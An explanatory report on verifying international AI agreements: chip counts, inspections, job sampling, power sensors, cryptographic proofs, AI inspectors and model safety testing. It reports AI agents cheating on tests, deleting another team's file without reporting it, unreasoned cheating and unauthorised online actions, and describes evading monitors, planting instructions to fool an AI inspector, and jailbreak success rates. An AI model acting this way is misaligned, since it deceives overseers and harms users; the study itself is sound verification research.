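China's own chips are not made in TSMC's inspected factories, so foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, so a year's output would equal about 120,000 H100s. If inspectors undercounted that output by 10%, China could equip a hidden cluster equivalent to 12,000 H100s, slightly above the smallest size that satellites can usually find.

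China would face the same difficulty with the United States on a larger scale. If 72% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips are American, a 1% undercount in the American register would leave out about 145,000 chips. China would therefore have good reason to ask for a more accurate count than it offered in return.

Some chips are in neither the United States nor China. American cloud companies run data centres around the world and rent them to foreign customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because the providers do not publish the figure. These data centres are not hidden, but a state could use them for forbidden work while using every chip on its own soil as declared. An agreement would therefore have to cover the computing that a state and its companies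 control abroad as well as the computing within its borders. The United States could obtain much of the information it needs about Chinese use by requiring its cloud companies to identify their customers. Chinese officials would need similar information about American projects in allied countries.

### Insiders and inspectors

A secret data centre needs builders, engineers and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. If each had a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year, a project with 500 people would have a 92% chance of being exposed that year, while one with 50 would have a 22% chance. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore keep its project small, use people it trusted and tell most of them very little.

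The Soviet Union's breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly such estimates can fail. Facing no inspections, Moscow expanded its secret weapons programme under cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not send inspectors to check. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that defectors eventually exposed the programme. The first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect.

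The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If the number was 30,000, the West gained one senior defector for every 420,000 years of work. At that rate, a data centre with 500 staff would produce one about every 840 years. That rate is too low for modern China, whose engineers travel, use foreign websites and change employers more freely than Soviet weapons scientists could. But it suggests that the 0.5% above could be far too high for a state that punishes disclosure severely. A whistleblower programme would need to provide a safe way to send evidence abroad and promise to protect the sender's family.

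Inspections could have tested the Soviet story about Sverdlovsk, but states often resist them. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added visits to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared the visits would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. It also doubted that they would catch cheats. Both objections would come up again with AI inspections.

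Inspectors need the right to arrive at short notice. A cluster of 10,000 H100s usually consists of 1,250 servers, weighing about 160 tonnes in total. With a few days' warning, its operators could remove them in about ten lorries. The cooling plant and heavy electrical equipment would be harder to remove, so inspectors should examine those as well as the server racks. Inspections would be most useful for following up leads from satellites, chip records or informants.

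The methods also differ in how much help they need from the state under suspicion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten of them into those a state can use alone, those that need access to facilities and those that need special hardware. Methods a state can use alone matter most before an agreement exists, and IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor foreign AI compute now. Several methods together should find more sites than any one alone, provided that no single trick defeats them all. If three methods each have an independent 50% chance of finding a site, the chance that at least one finds it is about 88%. Putting the site underground makes both ordinary and infrared imaging less effective, so those two should not count as independent.

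### How long a hidden project could last

Verifiers need to find a hidden cluster before the cheater finishes, and how long that takes depends heavily on what the agreement forbids. Suppose the combined search has a 10% chance each month of finding a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s. If the training limit is 10²⁶ operations, the cluster needs ten months to exceed it, and the verifiers have about a 63% chance of finding it first. If the limit is 10²⁴, as Scher and colleagues propose, the cluster needs only three days and the chance falls to about 1%. A stricter training limit therefore requires either a much better search for hidden chips or enough confidence in the initial chip count to rule out such a cluster.

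The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the plan for a pause from 2035 to 2040, has published the most detailed estimate of a covert project's progress. In its scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and would take more than a decade to build superintelligence. The group argues that progress depends mainly on compute, so a small project will be slow even if it learns about others' research.

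Critics have asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to cover ground that an open race might cover in one. The answer depends on how much AI progress comes from compute and how much from better methods, which a covert team could copy. *Additional research for Plan A* describes its model as a best guess and reports disagreement within the group that produced it. It also expects lie detectors and better monitoring to expose any such project by 2040, but those tools do not yet exist in the form the scenario needs. The estimate is more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for predicting how long a government has.

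### What nuclear verification can and cannot teach

Nuclear inspectors have spent decades looking for things that states want to hide. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 of the IAEA's tools and looks for an AI equivalent of each. The agency compares three streams of information: what a state reports, what inspectors measure, and what other sources show, including public ones. To go undetected, a false report has to match evidence that the state does not control. The same principle would work for AI. If a company's declared chips do not match its suppliers' sales records and the size of its cooling plant, inspectors know where to ask questions.

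Krawec rates three examples for near-term feasibility. A shared database of public information about AI scores highest because researchers could build one without any government's permission, and Epoch AI's database already provides part of this. Voluntary reports by developers score in the middle. Full inventories of the hardware in each data centre score low because they would need an international body with the power to demand them, and none exists.

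The comparison fails most clearly on measurement. Many of the IAEA's tools depend on the physical properties of nuclear material. In 2003, its inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop, even though Iran had renovated the building. Chips leave no comparable trace once removed. Missing uranium is also evidence that someone took it, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. The IAEA reaches its overall conclusions about a state roughly once a year. In that time, the hidden cluster in the last example could complete more than 100 forbidden runs.

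Nuclear history offers a better precedent for how rivals can develop methods together. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not come into force until 1990, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic readings taken far away. The rock beneath the Soviet test site carried the waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so a smaller explosion could produce the same reading, and Washington accused Moscow of breaches that may never have happened.

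In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its site, first in Nevada in August and then at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans favoured a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast it did so indicated the size of the explosion. Soviet scientists preferred seismic measurements, which the United States had also funded research on for decades, starting with Project Vela. Both sides could compare the methods on the same explosions. Two years later they agreed on a protocol that allowed both methods, with safeguards to keep the equipment from revealing how the bombs worked.

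*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as technical cooperation between rivals that helped arms control. The experiment worked partly because each side controlled the explosion at its own site and could limit what visitors learned. It also addressed a declared activity, since neither country was hiding the tests.

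A similar experiment could measure how well rivals find undeclared compute. Each country might set up a few clusters of different sizes in ordinary industrial buildings, tell a neutral referee where they were, and give the other six months to find them. The clusters could run harmless work on old chips, or be replaced by heaters that draw the same power. The result would replace some of the guesses above with a measured detection rate. Intelligence agencies might deliberately perform badly to conceal their abilities, so the two governments would probably learn more by limiting the search to commercial satellite images and agreed records.

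## Checking the work of declared data centres

Once a state has declared a data centre, its rival knows where the chips are but not what they are used for. An inspector can count the chips and tell from their heat that they are running, but cannot see whether they are running a model for customers or training a new one. The operator could prove that it had done no forbidden work by handing over all its data and model weights, but then the rival would have the model. Researchers are therefore looking for evidence that would reveal forbidden work and very little else.

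| Method | What a passed check shows | What the rival learns | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running a random sample of jobs | The sampled jobs match the operator's log | Match or mismatch, if the re-run happens on a sealed computer | Prototypes for inference, much harder for training |
| Sensors on power or network cables | The chips' activity resembles the declared work | Rough patterns from power, potentially everything from network traffic | Small experiments |
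| Cryptographic proofs | A reply came from one particular set of weights | Nothing about the weights | Working prototype, too costly for routine use |
| Security features in chips | A chip loaded the approved software | The software's fingerprint | On sale, but weak against an owner who attacks the hardware |
| Trusted AI inspector | An AI system found no breach in the records | A verdict | Proposal |

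### Re-running a random sample

Suppose the operator of Huawei's Horinger data centre declares that its chips do nothing except serve one tested model to customers. American verifiers could check this in five steps:

1. The operator logs every job, recording which model ran, on which chips, when, and with what input and output.
2. It promptly gives the verifiers a hash of each entry. A hash is a short string computed from the data, and changing a single letter of the data would change it, so the operator can no longer rewrite the log unnoticed.
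3. Later, the verifiers choose some of the jobs at random.
4. The operator loads those entries and the model onto a sealed computer that both sides trust.
5. The computer confirms that the entries match their hashes, runs the jobs again and reports only whether the outputs agree.

Let *s* be the share of jobs the verifiers check and *n* the number of forbidden jobs. Each forbidden job has a chance of 1 − *s* of escaping. If the verifiers choose each job independently, the chance that all *n* escape is (1 − *s*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one is

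1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

With 1% of jobs checked and 300 forbidden ones, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share checked | 10 forbidden jobs | 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Sampling works very well for detecting large training runs. In the earlier example of a data centre with 20,000 H100s, a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations would use 69 million of the 175 million chip-hours available in a year. If verifiers could examine six chip-hours chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of sampling the forbidden run at least once. But a 1% sample would have a 99% chance of missing a single request for help with a virus.

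The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict which jobs the verifiers will choose, which is why it has to hand over the hashes before they choose. It also assumes that re-running a forbidden job always exposes it. If a re-run exposed it only half the time, the 95% chance would fall to 78%. Most importantly, the formula assumes that the log is complete. An operator that left its secret training out of the log would pass every check, however many jobs the verifiers sampled.

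The checks also have to pass honest jobs. A GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip most developers use for AI) can give slightly different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and a tiny difference can change the next word of a reply. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted in May, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University has built a prototype that overcomes this problem. Part of the remedy is to record details such as how many requests the chip was handling at once. If a data centre ran a million jobs a day and verifiers re-ran 1% of them, wrongly failing even one honest job in 10,000 would produce about one false accusation a day.

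Both sides also have to trust the computer that does the re-running, which briefly holds the operator's weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using machines that have no network connection and repeating the same calculation on several kinds of hardware. The two sides could then compare results from an American and a Chinese machine, and a hidden flaw in one would make the results differ. Re-running 1% of Horinger's work would take at most about 810 H100-equivalents, and probably far fewer, because a chip can check all the words of a finished reply at once but has to generate them one at a time.

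Training is harder to re-run because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* describes a scheme in which an auditor trains the same model again on the same data, and both parties store fingerprints of the weights along the way. If their final results differ, they compare fingerprints from the halfway point, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons would find the step where they diverged. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run, which for 10²⁶ operations means another 69 million chip-hours. Re-running a few randomly chosen stretches between saved copies of the weights would take less computation, but the operator would have to store those copies and the exact order of the data.

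### Sensors for work missing from the log

Verifiers need a way to detect work that the operator has left out of the log. One source of evidence is the electric current a chip draws, which follows a different pattern when the chip trains a model than when it runs one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether this pattern could expose hidden training.

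Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and built a profile of three declared activities: reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. The profile contained no examples of training. The software then flagged any window that differed too much from the profile.

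Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training: alternating it with inference, running both at once, varying the timing of the training steps, padding them, and lowering the chip's power limit. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training. When run continuously, it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

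False alarms would add up in a large data centre because it would have so many sensors. If 100,000 chips each had a separate monitor with that alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 11,400 false alarms an hour, or 270,000 a day. Reducing that to one a day would require each monitor to average 274 years between false alarms.

The false-alarm rate for a busy data centre is unknown. Kimpson's one false alarm came during more than eight hours of idling, and the test included less than half an hour of declared inference. The inference produced no false alarms, but in so short a time that the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 per chip per hour, or 630,000 an hour across a site with 100,000 chips. Three days of testing could settle this. If 100,000 monitored chips did only honest work in that time and produced no false alarms, verifiers could be 95% confident that the rate across all of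 them was no more than one a day.

Verifiers could also ignore isolated alarms. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds and came at random, about 32 of the 100,000 monitors would be sounding at any moment. A forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 8,000 H100s for a year, so inspectors could wait until several hundred alarms sounded together. This would fail if one innocent cause, such as a software update, set off thousands of monitors at once. Signatures also drift, and in a side experiment, a profile recorded in a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

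The method's main weakness is that verifiers have to record permitted work on the operator's own chips. Kimpson used one set of recordings to build the profile and another, about 28 minutes long, to set the threshold for flagging a window as suspicious. Adding 90 seconds of training to the second set raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed every window of the best-disguised run. The monitor raised no more alarms on honest work than before, so inspectors would have had no sign of a problem.

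Some mistakes are easier to notice, such as leaving idling out of the recordings altogether. When Kimpson did this, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors can also run a known training job, which would expose a badly broken monitor. But the monitor corrupted by 90 seconds of training still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so the test job has to be as well disguised as real cheating would be. Inspectors also have to watch the original recording closely. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they compare warheads with a reference warhead, because they first have to know that the reference is genuine.

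The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than frontier models. Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the detector, as a hostile state would. Earlier detectors, which learned from examples of training, did well overall, but one caught only 43% of windows when the operator mixed small changes to a model with other work, a disguise Kimpson did not test. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, so someone still has to investigate whether it was training.

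Power readings reveal little about the content of the work, which makes them easier for an operator to accept. Devices on network cables can supply much more detail. The proposal for low-trust verification would use them as its main source of evidence, because they could identify each pass of data through a model, which chip ran it, and when. An operator could then leave a job out of its log only if the job sent nothing over a monitored cable. But the same cables may carry customers' messages and the model's weights. The device should therefore give the verifiers only hashes of the data and leave the data with the operator, who would have to produce it when challenged.

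Verifiers could also check what a chip is holding in memory, using a method that Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined at the FAR.AI meeting. Suppose a declared model fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. Verifiers could send the chip 20 gigabytes of random numbers to fill the rest and, at unpredictable moments, demand parts of them back within a fraction of a second. A chip that had used that space for a hidden model could not answer in time, unless it could fetch the numbers quickly from elsewhere.

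### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof would let verifiers check a job without a sealed computer and without receiving the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presented FlashProve, a system that proves that a particular reply came from a particular model. Anthropic's researchers built it with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

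With FlashProve, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint tied to one exact set of weights. Producing the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and it can be used for roughly 16 million requests. For each request, the developer's GPU then produces a proof that the committed weights generated the reply. The developer can produce these proofs in batches after sending the replies, so customers would not have to wait for them (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

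The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 GPU could prove about 110 tokens a second. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in 17 seconds. Producing the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model.

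Proofs take so much computation that no operator could prove every reply. A data centre with 81,000 H100s would need between 5.8 and 7.6 million more to do so. It is more practical to prove a random sample, which verifiers must choose after the operator has committed to its log. To keep the extra GPU time below 1%, the operator could prove about one reply in 7,200 to 9,400. By the formula above, verifiers would then have a 95% chance of catching an operator that had faked about 22,000 to 28,000 replies, which a large service might send in minutes.

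A valid proof shows where a reply came from, but not what else the chips were doing. Verifiers would have to work that out from the site's capacity. If they know that a data centre can produce at most 100 billion tokens a day with its declared model, and samples confirm that it produced 90 billion, at most a tenth of its capacity was free for anything else. An operator could defeat this check by secretly finding a way to run the model twice as fast, since the same 90 billion tokens would then leave more than half the capacity free. It could also hide idle capacity that it meant to use later by sending itself millions of pointless requests and processing them in the slower, declared way. Verifiers would therefore need to know how efficient the best methods for running the model were.

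FlashProve has other limits. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for most work by AI agents. The mathematical guarantee covers a formal description of the protocol, and Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that this description, its technical paper and the running code all match. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that no laboratory plans to deploy the system yet. Proofs about large training runs are further away. Researchers at the FAR.AI meeting were still discussing how to prove the amount of computing a training run had used.

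### Chips that report on themselves

Some AI chips can already report what software they are running, an approach called confidential computing. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of its software and signs the fingerprint with that key. A verifier lets the chip receive the key to encrypted data only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of the approved software. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes how a developer could use such tools to make customers' messages and model weights readable only on servers that have passed this check.

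The method adds little overhead to running a model and reveals little about the work. If the approved software could only run finished models, a valid report would be good evidence that the chip was not training a model. *AViD Workshop 2026* cautions that current versions are typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

Trust is a bigger problem between rivals. Chinese officials would have to believe that Nvidia had not kept copies of the keys and that the US government could not make the company sign false reports. American officials would have the same doubts about Huawei. A report from an Nvidia chip in China might convince American officials, but Chinese officials would worry about what else the chip was sending to the United States.

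The owner of a data centre also has physical possession of the chips, so a state with enough time and equipment might extract a key and use it to sign reports for software the chip never ran. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from what its protections cover. Tamper-detecting enclosures and surprise inspections would make such attacks riskier. For now, the chips' security features are better suited to protecting a company from its customers or hackers than to restraining a government.

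### An AI inspector that gives only a verdict

Re-running a job shows that the log is accurate, but someone still has to decide whether the job was permitted. A log might contain a thousand lines of code and a note that the code improves a spam filter. A human expert could judge whether the note was true, but would learn the operator's secrets by reading the code. An AI system could read the code instead and then have its memory wiped.

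The two states would agree on the AI model, its instructions and a short list of possible answers, such as "permitted", "forbidden" and "unclear". The operator would load the sampled records onto a sealed computer, where the model would read them and give one of those answers. Both sides would confirm that only the answer had left the machine, and then erase the machine.

Restricting the inspector to a short list of answers limits what the inspector can leak. If each verdict carried one bit and the inspector gave 10,000 verdicts a day, leaking a compressed copy of a 400-billion-parameter model (1.6 trillion bits) would take more than 400,000 years. But a rival that could choose its own questions might need only a few yes-or-no answers to learn a smaller secret, such as which training method a company used, so the questions have to stay fixed.

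Accuracy is a harder problem. Suppose the inspector reads 10,000 jobs a day and one is forbidden. If it catches 90% of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. A cheater could rely on its rival growing used to false alarms. Having a second model examine the flagged jobs would help, as long as the two models did not make the same mistakes.

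An operator could also attack the AI model inspecting its records. It might plant instructions in the records telling the model to approve them, or test disguises on a copy of the model until one worked. The state that supplied the model might have trained it to overlook certain work. Each side could contribute its own model and investigate whenever the two models disagreed, but an operator might still fool both. At the FAR.AI meeting, using AI for confidential analysis was still a question for future research.

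### Disclosing how companies divide their compute

A limit on the share of compute that goes to AI research requires totals as well as checks on single jobs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. Their process has four steps:

1. The company logs all its computing, including who started each job, which chips it used, for how long, and whether its results later fed into training.
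2. It converts the different chips into a common unit, sorts the work into categories with the help of AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much hardware sat idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The most important category is capabilities research, which covers any work that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that is not pacing itself spends 66% of its compute on this work, including 2% that serves customers while producing material the company later trains on. Under pacing, capabilities research falls to 20% and serving customers takes up 51%.

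Dean and Larsen think their basic process would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might really be using 26%. That would still be far below 66%, so the disclosure could show that the company had slowed down a lot.

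The same error would be too large if the goal were to enforce a limit on training. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 of them, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. The estimate is also a forecast, since no company has yet gone through such an audit.

Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about two loopholes that would not require a company to lie outright. It could have research done on computers outside the audit, or it could label capabilities research as something else. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, improves both its safety and its usefulness. To discourage mislabelling, companies would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects they had labelled as non-capabilities research, chosen at random with odds proportional to the compute each used. If mislabelled projects used a tenth of the compute in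 that category, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one, though a reader would still have to recognise it.

Customer privacy leaves another gap. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no transcripts, so the log would record how much they used it but not what they used it for. A company could pose as one of these customers to hide its own research. Dean and Larsen also propose penalties for false reports, first through the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later through financial disclosures or regulation with real liability.

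In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI would need verified disclosures of how compute is allocated, including plans that don't mention compute. For example, a rule that companies must wait three months before using a new model internally would have little effect if they could run it on computers that nobody is checking. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, reports only medium confidence in the argument.

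These disclosures would be only a first step between rival states. An American auditor might satisfy the US government that Google's figures were right, but China would have no reason to trust the auditor. China would want to sample the underlying records itself, which would again require sealed computers and limited verdicts. Even so, American and Chinese companies could usefully start keeping such logs now, so that verifiers have records to sample later.

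### Whether to verify inference or training first

Researchers disagree about whether verifiers should begin by confirming that declared chips are only running finished models, or by enforcing limits on training.

Inference is easier to check than training because the weights stay the same and each request is a separate job that verifiers can sample and re-run. Companies also have their own reasons to develop the tools, such as detecting an intruder who has tampered with a server. If a state could show that nearly all its chips were doing inference, it would also show that those chips were not training anything large.

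*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that governments could get much of this benefit with crude restrictions on servers, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. A training run has to preserve its updated weights, and a 400-billion-parameter model takes up about 800 gigabytes in a common format. If data could leave the server only through a one-gigabit-per-second link, saving a copy would take nearly two hours, so each wipe would destroy the latest progress. The paper estimates that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that worked around such restrictions, unless AI greatly accelerated their research. Given how much research AI now does, that exception weakens the estimate considerably. But governments could use even a few months' delay to build better checks.

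A data centre confirmed to be doing only inference could still be dangerous. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* points out that people could use a powerful existing model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that the model might be pursuing hidden aims. AI agents can also do AI research through inference alone. Modern training relies on inference too, because developers have a model attempt millions of problems and then adjust its weights according to which attempts succeeded. A cheater could generate the attempts in a declared data centre, pass them off as responses to customers, and send them to a smaller hidden site to adjust the weights.

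Verifiers could limit how much hidden information leaves a data centre by re-running enough of its outputs that the operator could disguise very little data as ordinary replies. The proposal for crude restrictions sets a target of less than 0.01% of traffic, or 100 megabytes per terabyte.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty takes the other approach and caps training at 10²⁴ operations. Lifland objects that delaying large training runs does little to slow the search for better methods. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, the first run permitted after a two-year delay would be as effective as a run nine times larger at the start of the delay. Progress could then come in a sudden burst, and others could steal the unused methods in the meantime. Lifland would rather cap the share of compute that goes to AI research, while Scher and colleagues rely on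 hard-to-verify restrictions on research into training methods.

Enforcing a cap on training depends partly on verifying inference, because inspectors need to know what the rest of the chips are doing. The lower the cap, the more of the site they must account for. Suppose they confirm that 90% of Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents are running approved models. The remaining 8,100 would take about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations, which leaves plenty of time to investigate. But they could perform 10²⁴ in less than four days, so to get a year's warning under a cap of 10²⁴, inspectors would have to account for 99.9% of the site. Verifying inference first therefore makes sense for an agreement with a high cap, while a cap as low as Scher and colleagues propose would need almost complete monitoring from the start.

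"AI 2040: Plan A", the AI Futures Project's plan for a pause from 2035 to 2040, shows how these demands could grow. Throughout the pause, verifiers would have to confirm that a growing stock of chips was running permitted models and not being used to develop better ones. If compute doubled every year and auditing still had a 6% error in 2040, the unverified compute would be nearly twice all the compute that existed when the pause began. The error rate would have to fall by about half every year to keep unverified compute constant.

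## Checking that a model is safe

Suppose American verifiers could account for every chip at Horinger and confirm that the site ran one approved model all year. They still would not know whether that model was safe. "This model is safe" combines four claims, and each needs different evidence:

1. The model lacks a dangerous ability. For example, it cannot guide an amateur through making a virus.
2. Its safeguards hold. If it has a dangerous ability, people without permission cannot get it to use that ability.
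3. It behaves as intended. It does not deceive its users or exceed its instructions on its own initiative.
4. The model that testers examined is the one in use.

A model with no dangerous abilities would need no safeguards against misuse, but the strongest models can already find and exploit software flaws, so a rival state has to check their safeguards and behaviour as well as their abilities. Safeguards give little protection once a developer publishes the model's weights. Test results are also no evidence of safety if the developer is running a different model from the one it submitted.

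### Whether a model lacks a dangerous ability

A single success can show that a danger exists, but failures are much weaker evidence of safety. Kimi K3 completed the simulated 32-step network attack in only one of ten attempts, which was enough to prove it could. When British and American testers gave it 41 known software flaws, it never gained full control of the target. Even if those flaws were a random sample of similar ones, its true success rate could be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

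As a rule of thumb, if testers' attacks fail *n* times in a row, the true success rate could still be up to about 3/*n*. After 300 failures, the rate could still be 1%, and an attacker who tried 1,000 times at that rate would almost certainly succeed. To be confident that an attacker making 1,000 attempts had no more than a 1% chance of succeeding even once, testers would need about 300,000 failures in a row.

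That calculation covers only one task, with fixed prompts and tools. A better prompt or a new tool could reveal an ability that the testers missed. Testers also have to plan for the possibility that a developer, or a capable enough model, might try to defeat the test. They can get firmer evidence by training a copy of the model on the dangerous task to see whether the ability appears, but this requires access to the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that, for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that testers have seen everything a model can do.

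Successes need checking too, because a model may have cheated. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Cheating included finding a published solution online. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of its records from one hacking benchmark. The two figures are not directly comparable, because NIST reviewed older data and warned that it might have missed cases. Even so, a rival that saw only the scores could badly overestimate a model's abilities.

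The best evidence that a model can't do a dangerous task is that it fails by a wide margin. If it fails the easy early steps even after testers have trained it on them, it is unlikely to manage the whole task. This approach can work for weak models, but for the strongest ones, MIRI's *Summary* of the research concludes that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them in 2026.

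Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, also thinks testing is falling behind. Taylor helped set up the US government's AI safety work in 2023 and says its main mistake was failing to place testers inside the leading companies. Most testing still happens after a model is finished, so it can show that something went wrong but not when it happened. Rival states would struggle to adopt Taylor's remedy, because few companies would let a foreign government's engineers watch a model in training.

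### Whether its safeguards hold

A rival can measure safeguards by attacking them. The American security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker reports how often a single attempt gets a model to help with a chemical or biological weapon. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%.

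Attackers can try repeatedly, so their overall chance of success is higher than those rates. At a 2.9% success rate, someone who made 24 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and companies can suspend their accounts. A success in the test also falls far short of a working weapon.

Gray Swan also runs public contests. Between 16 and 27 November, 4,508 people sent models 5.7 million messages and got past the safeguards in 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. Even at a 0.3% success rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A state could therefore promise that getting past its safeguards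 will take a certain number of attempts on average, say 1,000, and its rival could test this.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that would match everything found by the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with outsiders' attacks on its biological safeguards between April and September. China would have little reason to accept a company's report on itself. But an automated system can repeat its tests whenever the safeguards change, while a contest with thousands of people can't easily be repeated. Each state could also use its own automated system, so that a developer couldn't prepare its model for one known system.

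### Whether it behaves as intended

Safeguards protect against people who ask for something harmful, but a model can also do harm when asked for something ordinary. Gray Swan tests for one form of this, AI agents cheating to complete tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

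The table shows the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
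| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates for Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a rival could not judge a developer's next model by its last one. The rates also depend on the scenarios Gray Swan chose and may be quite different in everyday use. Deleting a colleague's file is not the same as escaping human control, though InternetUA cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

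Government testers have found similar behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. When testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents built on the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during another British evaluation.

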